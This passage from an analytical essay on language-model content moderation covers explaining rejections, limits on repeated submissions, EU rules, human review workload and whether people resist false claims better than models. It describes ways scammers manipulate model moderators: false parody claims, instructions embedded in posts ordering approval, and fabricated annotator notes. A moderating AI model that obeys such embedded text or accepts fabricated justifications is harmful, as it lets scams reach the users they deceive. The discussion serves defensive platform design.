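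The harm done by explaining an objection depends on what the author must do to satisfy it. If the platform tells a seller that a discount needs 30 days at the earlier price, the easiest response may be to charge that price for 30 days, as the rule intended. If it tells the seller that a parody label was missing, the seller can add one in seconds without making the advertisement any more honest. A platform can explain the first kind of requirement in detail at little risk. For the second kind, it would do better to ask for something checkable, such as a link to the advertisement that the post supposedly mocks, than to keep the requirement secret.

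Platforms can also give reasons without scores. Article 17 doesn't mention scores, and a score is far more useful to someone testing edits than to someone contesting a mistake. Suppose a platform removes advertisements that score 0.80 or more, and a scam scores 0.95. Its author has ten possible edits. Four lower the score by 0.04 each, six raise it by 0.04 each, and the effects add up. The scam passes only with all four helpful edits and none of the others, which brings its score to 0.79.

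An author who sees the scores can submit the original, try each of the ten edits separately and combine the four that helped, which takes 12 submissions. If the platform shows only verdicts, every single edit gets the same rejection, and trying the 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations in random order takes about 512 submissions on average to find the right one. The difference would normally be smaller, because real edits interact and usually more than one version would pass. But the heater seller loses nothing when the platform withholds the score, because the useful part of the explanation is that the price record is missing.

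Limiting repeat attempts works against authors who learn by trial and error. In the earlier example of ten arguments with an independent 5% chance each, a limit of three attempts would cut the adversary's chance of at least one approval from about 40% to 14%. The limit would have to count edited copies as the same advertisement, or the scammer could reset the count with a small edit. It should also let sellers submit new evidence, since an honest seller's first photograph of a receipt may be unreadable.

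The Act leaves less room for limiting complaints than for limiting uploads. Article 23, the rule against abusive reporting, covers complaints too, but only when someone frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. Platforms have to consider the share of such complaints as well as their number, and the person's intention where they can identify it. Twenty such complaints from a newsroom that publishes thousands of posts should therefore count for less than twenty from an account with 21 posts. These rules don't stop a platform from limiting how often someone uploads edited versions of a rejected advertisement, because a new upload isn't a complaint.

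A platform can also show the details to an independent examiner instead of the public. The Oversight Board has early, confidential access to Meta's new enforcement system. The Act requires public reports on automated moderation to include indicators of accuracy and possible error rates. An examiner might find that a model accepts false parody claims, without scammers learning how to word them. Such a review does little for the heater seller, who still needs a reason specific to the advertisement.

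### How much should people decide?

Neumann and Turk want people to make the decisions, with models only assisting them or supplementing their deliberation. They argue that users must be able to contest moderation, and that a model can't take responsibility for what it does. Making the model more accurate or impossible to persuade would not meet this objection. They also expect communities to lose expertise if volunteers stop applying their own rules, which matters for appeals because somebody has to know the community well enough to recognise a good objection. Their argument is about accountability, and they ran no experiment on whether people make better decisions.

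The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights organisation, accepts that automated moderation will stay. Its *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026) makes eight recommendations, including that automation should help human moderators, not replace them, and that companies should disclose when and how they use it. It also recommends that users be able to supply context when they appeal and that human moderators decide those appeals promptly. This is stricter than Article 20, which lets a model contribute to the decision as long as qualified staff supervise it.

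York and McSherry are mainly worried about wrongful removals. According to leaked Meta documents they cite, algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic-language content 77% of the time. Those algorithms predate Meta's current language models, so the figure is weak evidence of how reasoning moderators perform. It does suggest that some groups of users need appeals more than others, and a platform with few Arabic-speaking reviewers would have trouble hearing the appeals that matter most. In the first part of the same series, EFF also acknowledges that human reviewers look at horrific material, often for little pay, and that some suffer lasting psychological harm.

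CyberWell worries more about violations that stay up. In its October submission to the Oversight Board, it warns about disclaimers and suggests that language models could free human teams for complex cases. It also criticises platforms for inconsistent enforcement against accounts with large followings that repeatedly spread hate. This is a good objection to trusting established accounts more when they claim an exception, because a large audience isn't evidence of a legitimate purpose and makes a mistaken approval more harmful.

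The Oversight Board opened its inquiry on 1 October 2026 to prepare guidance for the whole industry. It asked for comments on how language models compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when cases should go to a person, what users should learn about automated decisions and appeals, and how to test and audit the systems. The Board mentioned bias and invented output in its questions but not authors who try to persuade the moderator, although a comment on testing could raise the subject. It had apparently not published its report by early December. The Board's response to Meta's March plan, as Aswad and colleagues put it, was that the move to more advanced models required independent oversight of how decisions are made during the transition.

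### A day's reviews

A hypothetical platform that receives 10 million posts a day and refers 0.5% of them to people would need 50,000 human reviews a day. At one minute each, these would take about 833 hours, or 104 eight-hour shifts. To fill those shifts seven days a week with people who each work five, the platform would have to employ about 146 reviewers, before allowing for breaks, holidays and training.

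A reviewer might recognise an obvious insult in one minute, but could hardly read an explanation and three attached files in that time. The table shows how the workload changes with the time per case and the number of decisions people make. The middle row assumes that the platform removes 3% of posts, which is close to the share of violations in the random Bluesky sample.

| What people review | Cases a day | Shifts at one minute | Shifts at five minutes |
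|---|---|---|---|
| Referred cases (0.5%) | 50,000 | 104 | 521 |
| Every removal (3%) | 300,000 | 625 | 3,125 |
| Every post | 10 million | 20,833 | 104,167 |

A company the size of Meta could afford to have people decide every referred case, even at five minutes each. Having them confirm every removal would be expensive but possible. They could not review every post, so even a platform that followed Neumann and Turk's advice would have to let software decide which posts human reviewers never see.

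The number of appeals may also rise. Complaining is free, and a language model can write a plausible complaint in seconds, so a scammer can easily contest every rejection. If that doubled the referral rate to 1%, the platform would need another 104 shifts at one minute per referral, or its reviewers would have to give honest complainants half as much time.

Appeals also reveal mostly wrongful removals, because a scammer who got a post approved by calling it parody has no reason to complain. Somebody else has to notice the scam and report it, and the people it fools are the least likely to do so. Human reviewers could check a random sample of approved posts, but if one approval in 1,000 depended on a false claim, 5,000 checks a day would find only about five such posts. The same effort should find more if reviewers check approved posts that the model rejects when it judges them without the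 author's remarks.

### Are people harder to persuade?

Human review protects less against false arguments if people are as easy to persuade as models. York and McSherry offer no evidence on this, and Neumann and Turk don't need it for their argument. No published experiment seems to have tested professional moderators and language models on the same posts with and without false claims.

The closest evidence comes from the RuleSafe-VL benchmark, in which human experts were much better than the best model at judging whether a case contained enough information for a decision. Recognising that a claim lacks support is an important part of resisting it, but nobody was trying to mislead those experts.

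Human reviewers probably have the clearest advantage over models against embedded instructions, because a person who reads an order to approve an advertisement has no tendency to obey it. An experienced reviewer should also recognise a false account of the policy, and can check a claimed clearance if the platform provides access to the record. The advantage is least certain for context claims, because a person who sees only a clip and its caption is no better than a model at telling a teacher's upload from an identical one meant to shock. People also miss context. In one of CyberWell's examples, a juice-box emoji stands for Jews, and a reviewer who didn't know this code could easily overlook it.

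A reviewer's independence also depends on what the platform shows them. If they read the model's reasoning first, a false claim that the model accepted looks like the platform's own analysis. In the experiment with fabricated annotators' notes, models abandoned many correct verdicts after reading the reasons in those notes. People might do the same, especially if they have only a minute per case. The platform could first show the reviewer the post, the complaint and the evidence, and reveal the model's verdict only after the reviewer has recorded their own.

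Even if human reviewers were no harder to persuade than a model on average, they would differ more from one another. If a false parody claim persuaded 30% of reviewers, a scammer who used it to contest 1,000 rejections would win about 300. A consistent model might accept the same claim nearly every time or almost never, and a scammer who finds a claim that the model accepts can keep using it.

The platform could require two reviewers to agree before it reverses a rejection. If they judged independently, the false claim would succeed 9% of the time instead of 30%. But if each reviewer accepted 80% of justified objections, the two together would accept only 64%, and the platform would need up to twice as many reviews. The platform might do better to spend the second reviewer's time checking evidence. The heater seller's receipts could be forged, and a reviewer with five minutes can compare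 them with the other website's prices.
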